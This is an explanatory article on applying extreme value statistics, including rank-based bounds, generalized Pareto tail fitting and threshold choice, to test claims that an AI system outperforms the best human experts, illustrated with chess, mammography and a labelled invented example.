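# Estimating whether an AI system exceeds the best human experts using extreme value statistics

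## What does it mean for an AI system to exceed the best human experts?

Evaluators often give an AI system and a group of professionals the same test, then report that the system performs "at expert level" or "above the top human experts". The second claim is much harder to support, because evaluators have usually tested a few dozen people, and the best people in the field are rarely among them. Extreme value statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a set of observations, offers a way to estimate the likely best scores in a whole profession from the highest scores in a sample of its members. Hydrologists use the same reasoning to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a much shorter record of river levels.

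The comparison matters to safety evaluators because a developer or regulator may require stronger safeguards once a model can outperform leading specialists at dangerous work, such as laboratory work with pathogens. Overestimating how well the best specialists perform leaves a dangerous system without those safeguards, while an underestimate means they are imposed before they are needed.

The statistics are useful only once "the best human experts" has been defined. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might progress from roughly human-level general intelligence to superintelligence, raises the question "compared to which humans?" but leaves a detailed answer outside its scope. It uses the median human as the benchmark for human-level general intelligence, and describes superintelligence as exceeding human abilities across virtually all tasks. These descriptions are enough for a broad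 discussion, but an evaluator interpreting a test score needs a more precise definition.

### Five claims under one phrase

"Better than the best experts" can stand for at least five claims about a system's score:

1. It is higher than the score of the best person who took the test.
2. It is higher than the scores of all but a small, stated fraction of a profession.
3. It is higher than the best person now alive would score.
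4. It is higher than the best performance anyone has ever recorded.
5. It is higher than any performance a human being could reach.

The following terms make these claims precise. The reference population is the defined group of N people whose best member the evaluator wants to compare with the AI. The distribution is the share of this group that would get each score if everyone in it took the test. A quantile is the score below which a stated fraction of the group falls, so 99 percent of people score below the 0.99 quantile, or 99th percentile. The tail is the part of the distribution that holds the highest scores. The sample maximum is the best score among the people who actually took the test, and it can be far below the best score in the reference population. A distribution may also have an endpoint, which is its highest possible value. A test marked out of 100 has an endpoint of 100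 however able the candidates are. Whether human skill at diagnosis or chess has its own endpoint is an empirical question, and only the fifth claim depends on the answer.

In chess, whether an engine exceeds the best humans depends on which humans it is compared with. Players have ratings on a common numerical scale (Elo). Imagine an engine rated 2850 in December 2026, whose makers have tested it only against a few grandmasters rated around 2600. It is better than the best person tested, far above the 99th percentile of tournament players, and above the best active player, since Magnus Carlsen leads the current list with 2804. But Carlsen reached 2882 in May 2014, so the engine falls short of the highest rating on record, and therefore of what humans can reach. An engine rated 2900 would pass that record, but not Carlsen's performance at a 2009 tournament in Nanjing, where his results corresponded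 to a rating of 3002. Nobody can tell just by looking at a list of past ratings whether a future player might reach 2900 too. Ratings from different decades are also not strictly comparable, which is another reason to distinguish "best alive" from "best ever".

Existing scales for AI progress make some of these distinctions but not others. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, which has a "Competent" level at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" level at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" level at the 99th and a "Superhuman" level above all humans. The framework's table, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), lists the chess program Stockfish as Superhuman but IBM's Deep Blue as a Virtuoso, although Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world champion, in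 a six-game match in 1997. In a profession of 10,000 people, a system exactly at the 99th percentile has 100 people ahead of it. Those 100 are the people most of us mean by "the best experts", and the scale has no level between the bottom of that group and the top.

A more recent proposal from the same company has the same gap. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) suggest rating an AI system by the percentage of a human sample that it outperforms on each of ten cognitive faculties. They note in a footnote that scoring at or above the sample maximum would be a somewhat stronger test, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. They also acknowledge that any practical sample is unlikely to capture the full scope of human capabilities. The two standards are easy to confuse. The paper's text places one hypothetical system at the 99th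 percentile, while the caption of the accompanying figure places the same system above the sample maximum.

Percentiles also depend on the reference population. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses the world population. It grades test questions by how rare success is, so that on a base-10 scale about one person in ten could answer a question at level 1, and one in a thousand at level 3. Comparing against everyone makes good sense for ordinary reasoning, but it can make an AI system look more capable than it is at specialised work. Fewer than one adult in a hundred is a radiologist, and even a mediocre radiologist presumably reads a mammogram better than 99 percent of adults. An AI system could therefore be in the top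 one percent of all people at reading mammograms and still be worse than the median radiologist.

The evaluator also has to choose the score. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* compared an algorithm with seven human reviewers who looked for prolonged seizures in recordings of brain activity. The algorithm caught 87.5 percent of the true cases, which put it at the 80th percentile of the reviewers. It correctly cleared 93.9 percent of the recordings without such a seizure, which put it at the 25th percentile. These positions are rough because there were only seven reviewers and eight true cases. Even with more data, someone would have to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed seizure before the two positions could be combined into one rank.

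### Why the average expert is the wrong yardstick

Most published comparisons address none of the five claims, because they compare the model with the middle of the distribution of expert scores and the claims are about the top. An expert baseline is the human score that an evaluation uses for comparison, usually the mean of the experts tested and sometimes the median. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, treats the mean as the default and requires evaluators to briefly justify any other summary of human performance, unless they use the same measure for the model. The mean is a reasonable default because it moves little when one more person takes the test and its margin of error is easy to calculate.

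Comparing a model with the median expert leaves open whether it exceeds the best one. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, for example, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting in work with human pathogens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives SecureBio's human reference as 31 percent accuracy, which is higher than the median score of expert biologists who answered questions in their own specialities. All the models in the report's comparison scored between 48.3 and 61 percent, well above the typical expert, even allowing for the experts having answered only part of the test. But the median would be the same whether the best biologist had scored 40 percent, which is lower than every model's score, or 90 percent, which is higher.

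How many experts outscore an AI system depends on how their scores are distributed, as well as on the system's lead over their mean. Suppose a system beats the mean of a profession of 10,000 people by 20 points. If the scores follow a bell curve (the normal distribution) with a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 10 points, then about 228 members of the profession outscore the system. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the expected number drops to 0.3, so most likely nobody does. The shape of the distribution also matters. If the standard deviation stays at 5 but the scores follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and thicker tails than the bell curve, the expected number rises to about 17.

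Some of the largest comparisons between an AI system and specialists come from mammography, the X-ray screening for breast cancer. *Stand-Alone Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (2019) compared a commercial system with 101 radiologists on 2,652 examinations, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen cancer case more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without cancer; guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. The system reached 0.840 and the average radiologist 0.814, and the paper concluded that the system was comparable to an average breast radiologist. The system did better than 62 of the 101 radiologists, but Physics World's *Artificial intelligence versus 101 radiologists* reported that it did worse than the best radiologists in every one of the nine collections of images.

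Testing more experts does not help show whether a system exceeds the best of them if the evaluator reports only their average. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, compared a newer system with 1,258 British readers, to their knowledge the largest group of specialised readers in such a comparison. The system scored 0.942 and the readers averaged 0.878, but the paper does not report how many readers scored higher than the system. The standard deviation of 0.029 given next to the human mean measures how average human performance varied across ten sets of test images. A claim about the best readers would need a measure of how much individual readers differed, so the system's lead of 2.2 of these standard deviations does not show that it outscored nearly 99 percent of the readers.

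Even in a tiny sample of experts, an AI system can beat the average and still be less accurate than the best one. *Artificial intelligence for the detection and classification of occupational pneumoconioses*, a review of AI for lung diseases that workers get from inhaling dust, describes a trial with three radiologists. The AI was right in 95.4 percent of cases, while the radiologists were right in 86.2, 93.1 and 96.6 percent, an average of about 92 percent.

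The best human performance on record can far exceed an ordinary human baseline. For years, researchers scored AI agents on Atari video games using a scale where 0 percent was random play and 100 percent was a standard human score. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, put the human world records on that scale and found a median of about 4,400 percent. Rainbow, one of the leading agents of the time, had a median of 200 percent, which looks superhuman. When they rescaled the scores so that the world records were 100 percent, Rainbow's median fell to 4.2 percent, and it beat the record in two games. Agents have improved since then, but claims of superhuman performance can go wrong in the same way outside games. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) made a similar complaint about tests of language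 understanding. It found no real evidence for claims of superhuman performance on those tests, but it also found the evidence too poor to show that humans were still ahead.

### An invented example: 200 experts out of 10,000

In this hypothetical example, a profession has 10,000 members. An evaluator picks 200 of them at random to take a test with no maximum score. An AI system takes the same test, under the same conditions of time and effort, and scores 105.

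The example is simpler than real life in two ways. Random selection gives every member of the profession the same chance of being included, so the 200 are not just the people who happened to be free or willing. There is also no maximum score, which prevents a ceiling effect, the loss of information that occurs when the best performers all reach the highest mark a test allows. If the best performer is twice as good as the runner-up, their scores can reflect that difference.

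The reference population here is the profession, with N = 10,000, and the evaluator wants to know how many of its members would score above the AI system's 105. The 200 observed scores show whether the system exceeds the best person tested, but the other 9,800 members have no scores. If none of the 10,000 would score above 105, the system exceeds the best living member of the profession on this test. If 100 of them would, it is at the 99th percentile. The average of the 200 scores cannot distinguish these cases. The highest scores in the sample are more informative, and tail fitting, the central technique of extreme value statistics, uses them to estimate the scores that nobody has observed.

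## What does beating every expert in a sample prove on its own?

Suppose the evaluator can test only 24 members of the same profession of 10,000, again picked at random, and the AI system outscores all 24. The random selection alone lets the evaluator draw some conclusions, whatever the distribution of scores, but they fall well short of showing that the system is better than the best expert.

### The chance of coming first by luck

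Suppose the system's score is like one more random draw from the profession. With 24 experts in the sample, there are 25 scores, and each is equally likely to be the highest. The system therefore comes first with probability 1/25, or 4 percent. With n experts, the probability is 1/(n+1).

This argument needs only exchangeability, which means that shuffling the scores among the 25 test-takers would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give a standard example: random sampling from a finite population without picking anyone twice. Kuchibhotla (2020), in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*, shows that exchangeability makes every ranking equally likely, so 4 percent is a valid p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this good if the hypothesis is true. Getting the p-value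 down to 5 percent takes at least 19 experts. Ties, which are common on tests that award whole marks, complicate the ranking. Kuchibhotla breaks them at random by adding a little noise to every score. An evaluator can instead count each tie as a loss for the AI, which makes the test stricter.

So the evaluator can reject, at the usual 5 percent level, the hypothesis that the system resembles a randomly chosen professional. But a system can be much better than a typical professional and still be worse than the best. A system at the 99th percentile has 100 people ahead of it, and a random sample of 24 misses all of them with probability 0.99^24, or about 79 percent. A system at the 95th percentile, with 500 people ahead of it, still beats all 24 experts 29 percent of the time.

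Neuropsychologists test a similar hypothesis when they compare one unusual patient with a small control group. *A taste for words and sounds* is a case report on SC, a person who experiences tastes on hearing words and other sounds. It uses a modified t-test whose null hypothesis is that SC's score comes from the same distribution as the controls' scores. Rejecting this hypothesis shows that SC differs from the controls, but not that SC is the most extreme case alive.

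### How many people could still be ahead

Let p be the share of the reference population who would outscore the system. A randomly chosen expert fails to outscore it with probability 1 − p, and n experts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean sweep becomes. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean sweep would happen only 5 percent of the time:

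(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 24 the bound is 11.7 percent. In a profession of 10,000, about 1,170 people could still be better than the system.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same formula for small trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. They warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless from a handful of unharmed patients. A sample of 24 experts in which none outscores the AI is equally weak evidence that no expert does.

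For mental arithmetic, the bound is roughly 3 divided by n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" for samples larger than 30. At n = 24 it gives 12.5 percent, which is a little too high. At n = 200 it gives 1.5 percent and the exact formula gives 1.49, so even if the system beat all 200 experts in the earlier example, up to about 149 people could still be better.

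The bound is a worst case. We would also expect a clean sweep if nobody were ahead of the system, and the formula doesn't indicate where between 0 and 1,170 the true number probably lies. Estimating that requires a prior, which states how plausible each value of p was before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that the answer depends heavily on the prior, even among priors that statisticians regard as neutral. For 24 experts, a prior that treats all values of p as equally likely gives a 95 percent bound of 11.3 percent, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives about 7.6 percent.

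Winkler and colleagues also show that a seemingly cautious bound can understate a risk. A screening programme had correctly cleared about 13,000 newborns when it returned its first positive result, for the daughter of one of the researchers. Using the rule of three's upper bound on the test's false-positive rate, they calculated a 1.8 percent probability that she had the disorder. Using their best estimate of the rate, which was lower, they calculated 5.3 percent. Similarly, assuming that 1,170 people are better than the AI system helps avoid exaggerating its abilities, but it errs in the wrong direction when the question is whether the system is dangerous. They recommend reporting the whole distribution of plausible values instead of a single bound.

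### How many experts the system has to beat

An evaluator can also choose a percentile first and use the formula to work out how many experts to test. To claim with 95 percent confidence that a system is above the quantile q, the evaluator needs a sample of n experts large enough that q^n is at most 0.05. The table lists these sample sizes, along with the larger ones needed if the system loses to one or two of the experts.

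| Claim: the system is above the | People who could still be ahead, out of 10,000 | Experts needed if it beats them all | If it loses to one | If it loses to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 1,000 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95th percentile | 500 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99th percentile | 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9th percentile | 10 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Engineers know some of these numbers from a method that the statistician Samuel Wilks worked out in the 1940s. Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, discuss its use for nuclear reactors. Analysts run a computer model of the reactor 59 times with randomly varied inputs and take the highest result, which has a 95 percent chance of exceeding the 95th percentile of all possible results. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) lists 59 and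 299 among the sample sizes for the same kind of calculation.

Cutting the number of people who might be ahead to a tenth takes about ten times as many experts. Few evaluators could recruit 299 specialists, and 2,995 would be almost a third of the profession. When the sample is that large a share of the profession, somewhat fewer experts are needed, because each person tested leaves fewer untested people who could be better. About 2,590 would be enough for the 99.9th percentile, but the reduction is negligible for samples of a few dozen.

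One or two defeats weaken the claim considerably. If the system loses to k of the n experts, the upper bound on p is the value at which a random sample would contain k or fewer better people only 5 percent of the time. The binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in repeated independent trials, gives this probability. With 24 experts, one loss raises the bound from 11.7 to 18.3 percent, and two losses raise it to 24.0 percent. The p-value also rises. A random member of the profession would finish in the top two of 25 with probability 8 percent and in the top three with probability 12 percent, so the evaluator could no longer reject the hypothesis that the system is an ordinary professional.

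Counting the system's losses in whole numbers wastes some information. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) criticises Wilks's method as too conservative in small and moderate samples for this reason. For example, an evaluator with 80 experts has more than the 59 needed for the 95th percentile but fewer than the 93 needed to allow for a loss. Beating all 80 would support the claim with 98.3 percent confidence, but a single loss would bring the confidence below 95 percent.

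All these figures depend on random selection. McVittie, Lysy and Asgharian (2026), in *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias*, simulated studies of survival times that over-represented long survivors. In almost every case, the standard formula gave well below the 95 percent confidence it should have. A sample of volunteer experts could mislead in a similar way.

### The best person is almost never in the sample

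The claim that a system exceeds the best living expert is about one person, and a random sample of n of the N experts includes that person with probability n/N. For 24 experts out of 10,000, that probability is 0.24 percent. Even the sample of 200 has only a 2 percent chance of including the best expert.

Without assumptions about the distribution of scores, an evaluator would have to test almost everyone in the profession to show that a system beats the best expert. Suppose exactly one person in the profession is better than the system. The system beats everyone in a random sample of n of the N members unless the sample includes that person, so the probability that it does is 1 − n/N. To bring that probability down to 5 percent in a profession of 10,000, the evaluator would have to test 9,500 people.

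By the same symmetry as before, one more randomly chosen expert would have a 1 in 25 chance of beating the best of the 24. On average, the sample maximum therefore lies at about the 96th percentile of the profession, or at n/(n+1) for a sample of n. Each of the 9,976 untested members has the same 1 in 25 chance, so on average 399 of them are better than the best person tested.

The number varies widely from sample to sample. In one sample out of 20, the best of the 24 is below the 88.3rd percentile, with more than 1,170 people ahead, which is where the earlier bound comes from. The best is above the 99.8th percentile, with only about 20 people ahead, equally often. In an example from Pál and Makai, the highest value ranged from 22 to 132 across 1,000 samples of 59 values drawn from the same skewed distribution. If an evaluator repeats a study with a fresh random sample of the same size, the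 new top score is higher than the old one half the time, so an AI system that narrowly beat the first group's best expert could easily lose to the second group's.

### What changes if scores follow a bell curve

So far the argument has used only ranks, which can show how many people might be ahead of the system but not by how many points. Estimating that gap requires an assumption about the shape of the score distribution. If scores are normally distributed, the expected maximum of a sample depends only on the mean, the standard deviation and the sample size. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives it as 0.85 standard deviations above the mean for 3 people, 1.95 for 24 and 2.75 for 200. For 10,000 people, simulation gives 3.85.

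The value for 3 people matters because some published comparisons use panels that small. The expected maximum grows slowly with sample size. Increasing the sample from 24 people to 10,000, a factor of more than 400, only about doubles the expected distance between the mean and the top score.

That remaining distance can be large. If the profession's mean score is 60 and its standard deviation is 10, the best of 24 experts will score about 79.5 on average and the best of all 10,000 members about 98.5. An AI system that scores 85 would beat all 24 experts in about 86 percent of random samples, but about 62 members would score higher than the system, the best of them by 13 or 14 points.

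This calculation assumes a bell curve, which 24 scores can hardly confirm in the far upper tail. Under the Laplace distribution, the thicker-tailed alternative from the earlier example, the expected maximum of 24 people is about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, close to the bell curve's 1.95. But for the profession's 10,000 people it is about 6.4 instead of 3.85, which puts the best member's expected score at about 124 instead of 98.5.

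## How does extreme value theory estimate scores beyond the best person tested?

Extreme value theory makes the choice between a bell curve and a thicker-tailed distribution less arbitrary by modeling only the tail. Above a high enough score, the tails of nearly all common distributions follow one family of curves. The evaluator needs to estimate only two numbers, a scale and a shape, from the highest scores in the sample.

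Extreme value theory still assumes that the tail of the score distribution continues above the best observed score in the same pattern as just below it. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, note that there is no information in regions without data, so any guarantee about those regions depends on something the data cannot confirm. Assuming that the tail's pattern continues is much weaker than assuming a bell curve for the whole profession, but it can be wrong.

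### Two theorems about the tail

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which dates from 1928 and 1943, is about the best score in a large group. Take n people at random and call their highest score M. Larger groups have higher maxima, so to compare groups of different sizes we subtract a suitable number b from M and divide by a suitable positive number a. If the distribution of this rescaled maximum approaches any limit as n grows, other than a single point, the limit belongs to the generalized extreme value distribution (GEV). For a large group, then,

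Pr(M ≤ x) ≈ exp{−[1 + ξ(x − b)/a]^(−1/ξ)}.

Here b is the location parameter, a is the scale, and ξ is the shape. The formula applies wherever the expression in square brackets is positive, and at ξ = 0 it becomes exp{−exp[−(x − b)/a]}. The theorem gives a limiting distribution for maxima, roughly as the central limit theorem does for averages.

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem of the 1970s is about everyone who scores above a high threshold u. Such a score is an exceedance, and its excess y is the number of points by which it passes u. Under the same condition as before, the excesses approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) once u is high enough:

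Pr(excess ≤ y) ≈ 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

When ξ = 0, the right-hand side becomes 1 − exp(−y/σ). The scale σ depends on the threshold, but ξ is the same as in the GEV.

*Ranking, and other Properties, of Elite Swimmers using Extreme Value Theory* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2019) shows that the GEV and the GPD describe the same tail. In a large group, the number of people who score above a high value x approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare events, with mean Λ(x) = [1 + ξ(x − b)/a]^(−1/ξ). The group's best score is below x exactly when nobody scores above x. The probability of this is exp[−Λ(x)], which is the GEV. Among people who score above the threshold u, the share who score above x is Λ(x)/Λ(u), which simplifies to the GPD with σ = a + ξ(u − b). An evaluator can therefore fit the tail to individual scores and use it to calculate the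 chance that nobody in a profession beats a given score.

### What the sign of ξ means

If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a maximum possible score. The uniform distribution, in which every score between 0 and 100 is equally likely, has ξ = −1. If ξ is zero, the tail usually has no endpoint, but it thins out faster than any power law. On a power law curve, each doubling of the score cuts the number of people above it by the same factor. The exponential and normal distributions have ξ = 0. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and a few people can be far ahead of everyone else. *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach* (Bücher and Zhou, 2018) lists ξ for many distributions, including 1 for the Cauchy distribution and 1/ν for Student's t with ν degrees of freedom.

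The sign of ξ matters a great deal when extrapolating from 200 people to 10,000. In every row of the table below, one fifth of a profession of 10,000 scores above 70 and σ is 8 points. Only ξ changes. The one-in-10,000 level is the score that one member in 10,000 should exceed.

| ξ | Type of tail | Familiar distributions of this type | One-in-10,000 level | Members expected above 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
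| −0.2 | Bounded | Uniform | 101 | 0.06 |
| 0 | Exponential | Exponential, normal | 131 | 25 |
| 0.2 | Heavy | Student's t, Cauchy | 213 | 86 |

The scale matters too. The normal and Laplace distributions both have ξ = 0, yet their predictions for the best of 10,000 differed by about 25 points. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the top tenth of a normal population scores on average 4.7 points above the cutoff for that tenth, compared with 7.1 points for a Laplace population. An evaluator can see this difference directly, given enough high scores.

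### When the theorems fail or mislead

Neither theorem guarantees that a limit exists. Counts that follow a Poisson distribution, such as the number of errors a proofreader finds in an hour, have none, because the gaps between whole numbers stay large compared with the spread of the highest values. Some tails are so heavy that no rescaling produces a limit. The method also fails when a test has a ceiling. If 2 percent of a profession would get full marks, the best score in almost every large group is full marks.

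Ordinary rounding is a less serious problem. Belzile and Davison (2026) note in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* that an analyst can treat a rounded value as an interval, so a mark of 83 represents any score between 82.5 and 83.5.

The theorems in their basic form also require independent scores from a single distribution. A random sample from a mixed population can meet this requirement and still give a misleading estimate. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 professionals have special training that makes them far better than the rest. A random sample of 200 would include about two of them. The other high scores would come from people without the training, so the fitted tail would mostly describe the wrong group. The limit theorem still holds for the whole profession, but only at thresholds far too high for a sample of 200 to support.

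Even for well-behaved distributions, estimates of ξ may remain far from their limit at high thresholds. Belzile and Davison fitted the GPD to ten million exceedances from a normal distribution, whose true limit is ξ = 0. They obtained ξ = −0.123 above the 90th percentile and −0.088 above the 99th. The fitted curve matched the true quantiles closely down to tail probabilities of about one in 10,000. But the fit above the 90th percentile implies a maximum score between five and six standard deviations above the mean, although a normal distribution has no maximum. A negative estimate of ξ is therefore weak evidence that human performance has a limit, even when the same fit gives a good estimate of the best score among a few thousand people.

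### Choosing the threshold

The peaks-over-threshold method fits a GPD to all observations above a chosen high threshold. In the example of the 200 experts and the AI system that scored 105, suppose the evaluator sets the threshold at u = 70 and 40 experts score above it.

The threshold must be low enough to leave enough scores for estimation, but setting it too low biases the estimates by including scores that provide little information about the tail. Belzile and Davison suggest keeping at least about 20 scores above the threshold. They advise against always using the same fraction of the data, because with a larger sample the analyst can set a higher threshold and still have enough scores.

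Two plots help with the choice. The mean-excess plot shows, for each candidate threshold v, the average number of points by which the people above v exceed it. If the GPD holds above u and ξ is less than 1, this average is

e(v) = [σ + ξ(v − u)]/(1 − ξ),

which is a straight line in v. For σ = 8 and ξ = −0.2 it falls from 6.7 points at a threshold of 70 to 5.0 at 80 and 3.3 at 90. The evaluator looks for the lowest threshold above which the plot is roughly straight.

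The stability plot uses another property of the GPD. If the GPD describes the scores above u, it also describes those above any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a new scale of σ + ξ(v − u). The evaluator refits the model at a series of thresholds and plots the estimates of ξ with their confidence intervals. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) recommends the lowest threshold above which the estimates look approximately constant, allowing for their uncertainty. In the example, the scale should drop from 8 at a threshold of 70 to 6 at 80. But only nine or ten of the 200 experts are likely to score above 80, so the estimates there would be too imprecise to confirm this.

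Two careful people can read the same plot differently, so *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) proposes an automatic rule to address this. Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 selection procedures and found none that was best for every distribution. Most distributions change gradually from middle to tail, so they have no "correct threshold".

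The choice of threshold may affect the final answer less than it affects ξ. Belzile and Davison applied most of the procedures to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padova. The procedures that fit a GPD or an extension of it chose between 34 and 663 exceedances and gave estimates of ξ from 0.07 to 0.24, but their estimates of the once-in-a-century rainfall ranged only from 108 to 125 millimetres. Procedures based mostly on the Hill estimator, which works only for heavy tails, gave between 48 and 348 millimetres. An evaluator has even less reason to use the Hill estimator, because test scores may well have a bounded tail. The Padova series is also more than 16 times as long as the list of 200 scores, so estimates from the scores may not agree as closely.

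In Belzile and Davison's simulations, the threshold that gave the best estimate of the 99.9th percentile was usually between the 87th and 90th percentiles, though an analyst cannot know the best threshold in practice. With 200 experts, the 90th percentile leaves 20 exceedances, which is the bare minimum. The threshold of 70 is at the 80th percentile, which leaves twice as many scores but introduces some bias.

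### Estimating the scale and the shape

The evaluator now has k = 40 excesses, y1 to yk. Maximum likelihood chooses the σ and ξ under which these excesses would have been most probable. A computer searches for the values that maximise

−k ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ ln(1 + ξyi/σ).

When ξ is below −1, the likelihood can grow without limit as the endpoint approaches the highest observed score, so software has to look for a peak elsewhere. According to Bücher and Zhou, the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the true ξ as the sample grows if ξ is above −1, and the distribution of its errors approaches a bell curve if ξ is above −1/2. Belzile and Davison warn that the estimates can be heavily biased in small samples.

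Probability-weighted moments need only a calculator. Ferreira and de Haan (2013), in *On the block maxima method in extreme value theory*, give them in a convenient form. Let P be the average excess. Then multiply each excess by the share of exceedances that rank above it, so that the top score counts for nothing and the lowest counts for almost its full value, and let Q be the average of the results. With R = P/(2Q) − 1, the estimates are

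ξ = 1 − 1/R and σ = P/R.

If the 40 excesses have P = 6.67 and Q = 1.82, then R is about 0.83, which gives ξ = −0.2 and σ = 8. This method works well in small samples, and its estimate of ξ converges to the true value whenever ξ is below 1. Its drawback here is that the fitted endpoint can be lower than a score that somebody in the sample achieved.

The moment estimator, a less common choice, extends the Hill estimator to tails of every type. It uses the logarithm of each exceedance divided by the threshold, ln(x/u). If M1 is the average of these logarithms and M2 is the average of their squares, then

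ξ = M1 + 1 − 1/[2(1 − M1²/M2)].

All the scores must be positive, and adding 50 marks to everyone's score changes the estimate of ξ even though the gaps between scores stay the same. That is a drawback for tests, where the zero point is often arbitrary. Maximum likelihood and probability-weighted moments do not have this problem, and their estimates on the Padova data were almost identical.

### Checking the fit

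The usual check is a quantile-quantile plot, which plots the observed scores in order against the scores that the fitted curve predicts for the same ranks. With 40 exceedances, the fitted values σ = 8 and ξ = −0.2 predict a median of about 75 and a top score of about 91. If the actual top score were 120, the fit would be wrong, because 120 is above the curve's endpoint. To judge smaller discrepancies, the evaluator can simulate many sets of 40 scores from the fitted curve, refit the curve to each, and see how far the points usually fall from the line where observed and predicted scores are equal. Formal tests of fit also exist, but they may miss a poor fit when there are few exceedances.

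A plot that shows a good fit supports the model only over the range of the data. Belzile and Davison's plot for Padova showed a good fit at a low threshold, but the uncertainty was very wide at the highest values. In the example, the plot checks the model for scores from 70 to the low 90s, but the evaluator wants to know about scores above 100.

### The best of 10,000 experts

To describe the whole profession, the evaluator combines the fitted curve with the share of people above the threshold, here 40/200 = 0.2. Write this share as φ. The probability that a randomly chosen member scores above x is

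p(x) = φ[1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

Setting this equal to 1/N and solving for x gives the one-in-N level:

x_N = u + (σ/ξ)[(Nφ)^ξ − 1].

If ξ is zero, the level is u + σ ln(Nφ). If ξ is negative, the level approaches the endpoint, u − σ/ξ, as N increases.

For the 200 experts, the endpoint, which is the estimated limit of human performance, is 70 + 8/0.2 = 110. The one-in-10,000 level, which is the estimated score of the best member of the profession, is 70 + 40 × (1 − 2,000^(−0.2)), or about 101. The AI system's score of 105 is between the two. This supports the third of the five claims at the start, that the system exceeds the best person now alive, and contradicts the fifth, that it exceeds any performance a human being could reach.

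The best person in the profession will probably score above the one-in-N level. On average one member does, and the chance that nobody does is about 37 percent. Even if the fitted curve were exactly right, the best of 10,000 people would score between 98.6 and 105.8 in 95 percent of such professions. Calculating the chance that somebody beats the AI system is therefore better than comparing 105 with 101.

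The probability that a given member scores above 105 is 0.2 × (1 − 0.2 × 35/8)^5, or about 6 in a million. Among 10,000 members, the expected number above the system is 0.06. By the Poisson formula, the chance that nobody is above it is exp(−0.06), or about 94 percent. This point estimate treats σ and ξ as known, but with 40 exceedances the errors in both are large.

This result depends on the size of the system's margin, which the tail fit uses in addition to wins and losses. A count of wins and losses alone allowed for up to 149 members of the profession to be better than the system. The best of the 200 would typically score about 92, which is 13 points below the system. If the system had scored only 95, it would still have had about a 74 percent chance of beating all 200, but the same curve would put about 15 members of the profession ahead of it.

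With a bounded tail, moderate errors in the size of the reference population have little effect on the estimates. If the profession had 20,000 members instead of 10,000, the estimated score of its best member would rise by only about one point, and the chance that nobody beats the system would drop from 94 to 89 percent. A tenfold error matters more, since with 100,000 professionals that chance would be about 54 percent.

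*A general estimator for the right endpoint* (Fraga Alves, Neves and Rosário, 2014) gives a method for estimating the endpoint without estimating ξ. The method adds to the sample maximum a weighted average of the gaps between the threshold score and the scores just below it, so the estimate is never below the highest observed score. Because the method assumes that an endpoint exists, the paper also provides a test of the sign of ξ. The test divides the distance from the threshold to the estimated endpoint by the distance from the threshold down to a lower-ranked score. An unusually small ratio indicates a bounded tail, and an unusually large one indicates a heavy tail.

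### When to use block maxima instead

The older method, block maxima, divides the observations into groups of equal size, keeps the best score from each, and fits the GEV to those maxima. If each block has m people, the one-in-N level is approximately

x_N = b + (a/ξ)[(N/m)^ξ − 1].

For a one-off test of experts, the block maxima method wastes data. The evaluator would have to split the 200 people arbitrarily, say into ten groups of 20. On average, three or four of the ten best scores would then be dropped because someone better was in the same group, and lower scores from weaker groups would replace them. A different random split would also give a different answer. Peaks over threshold keeps every score above the threshold and needs no split.

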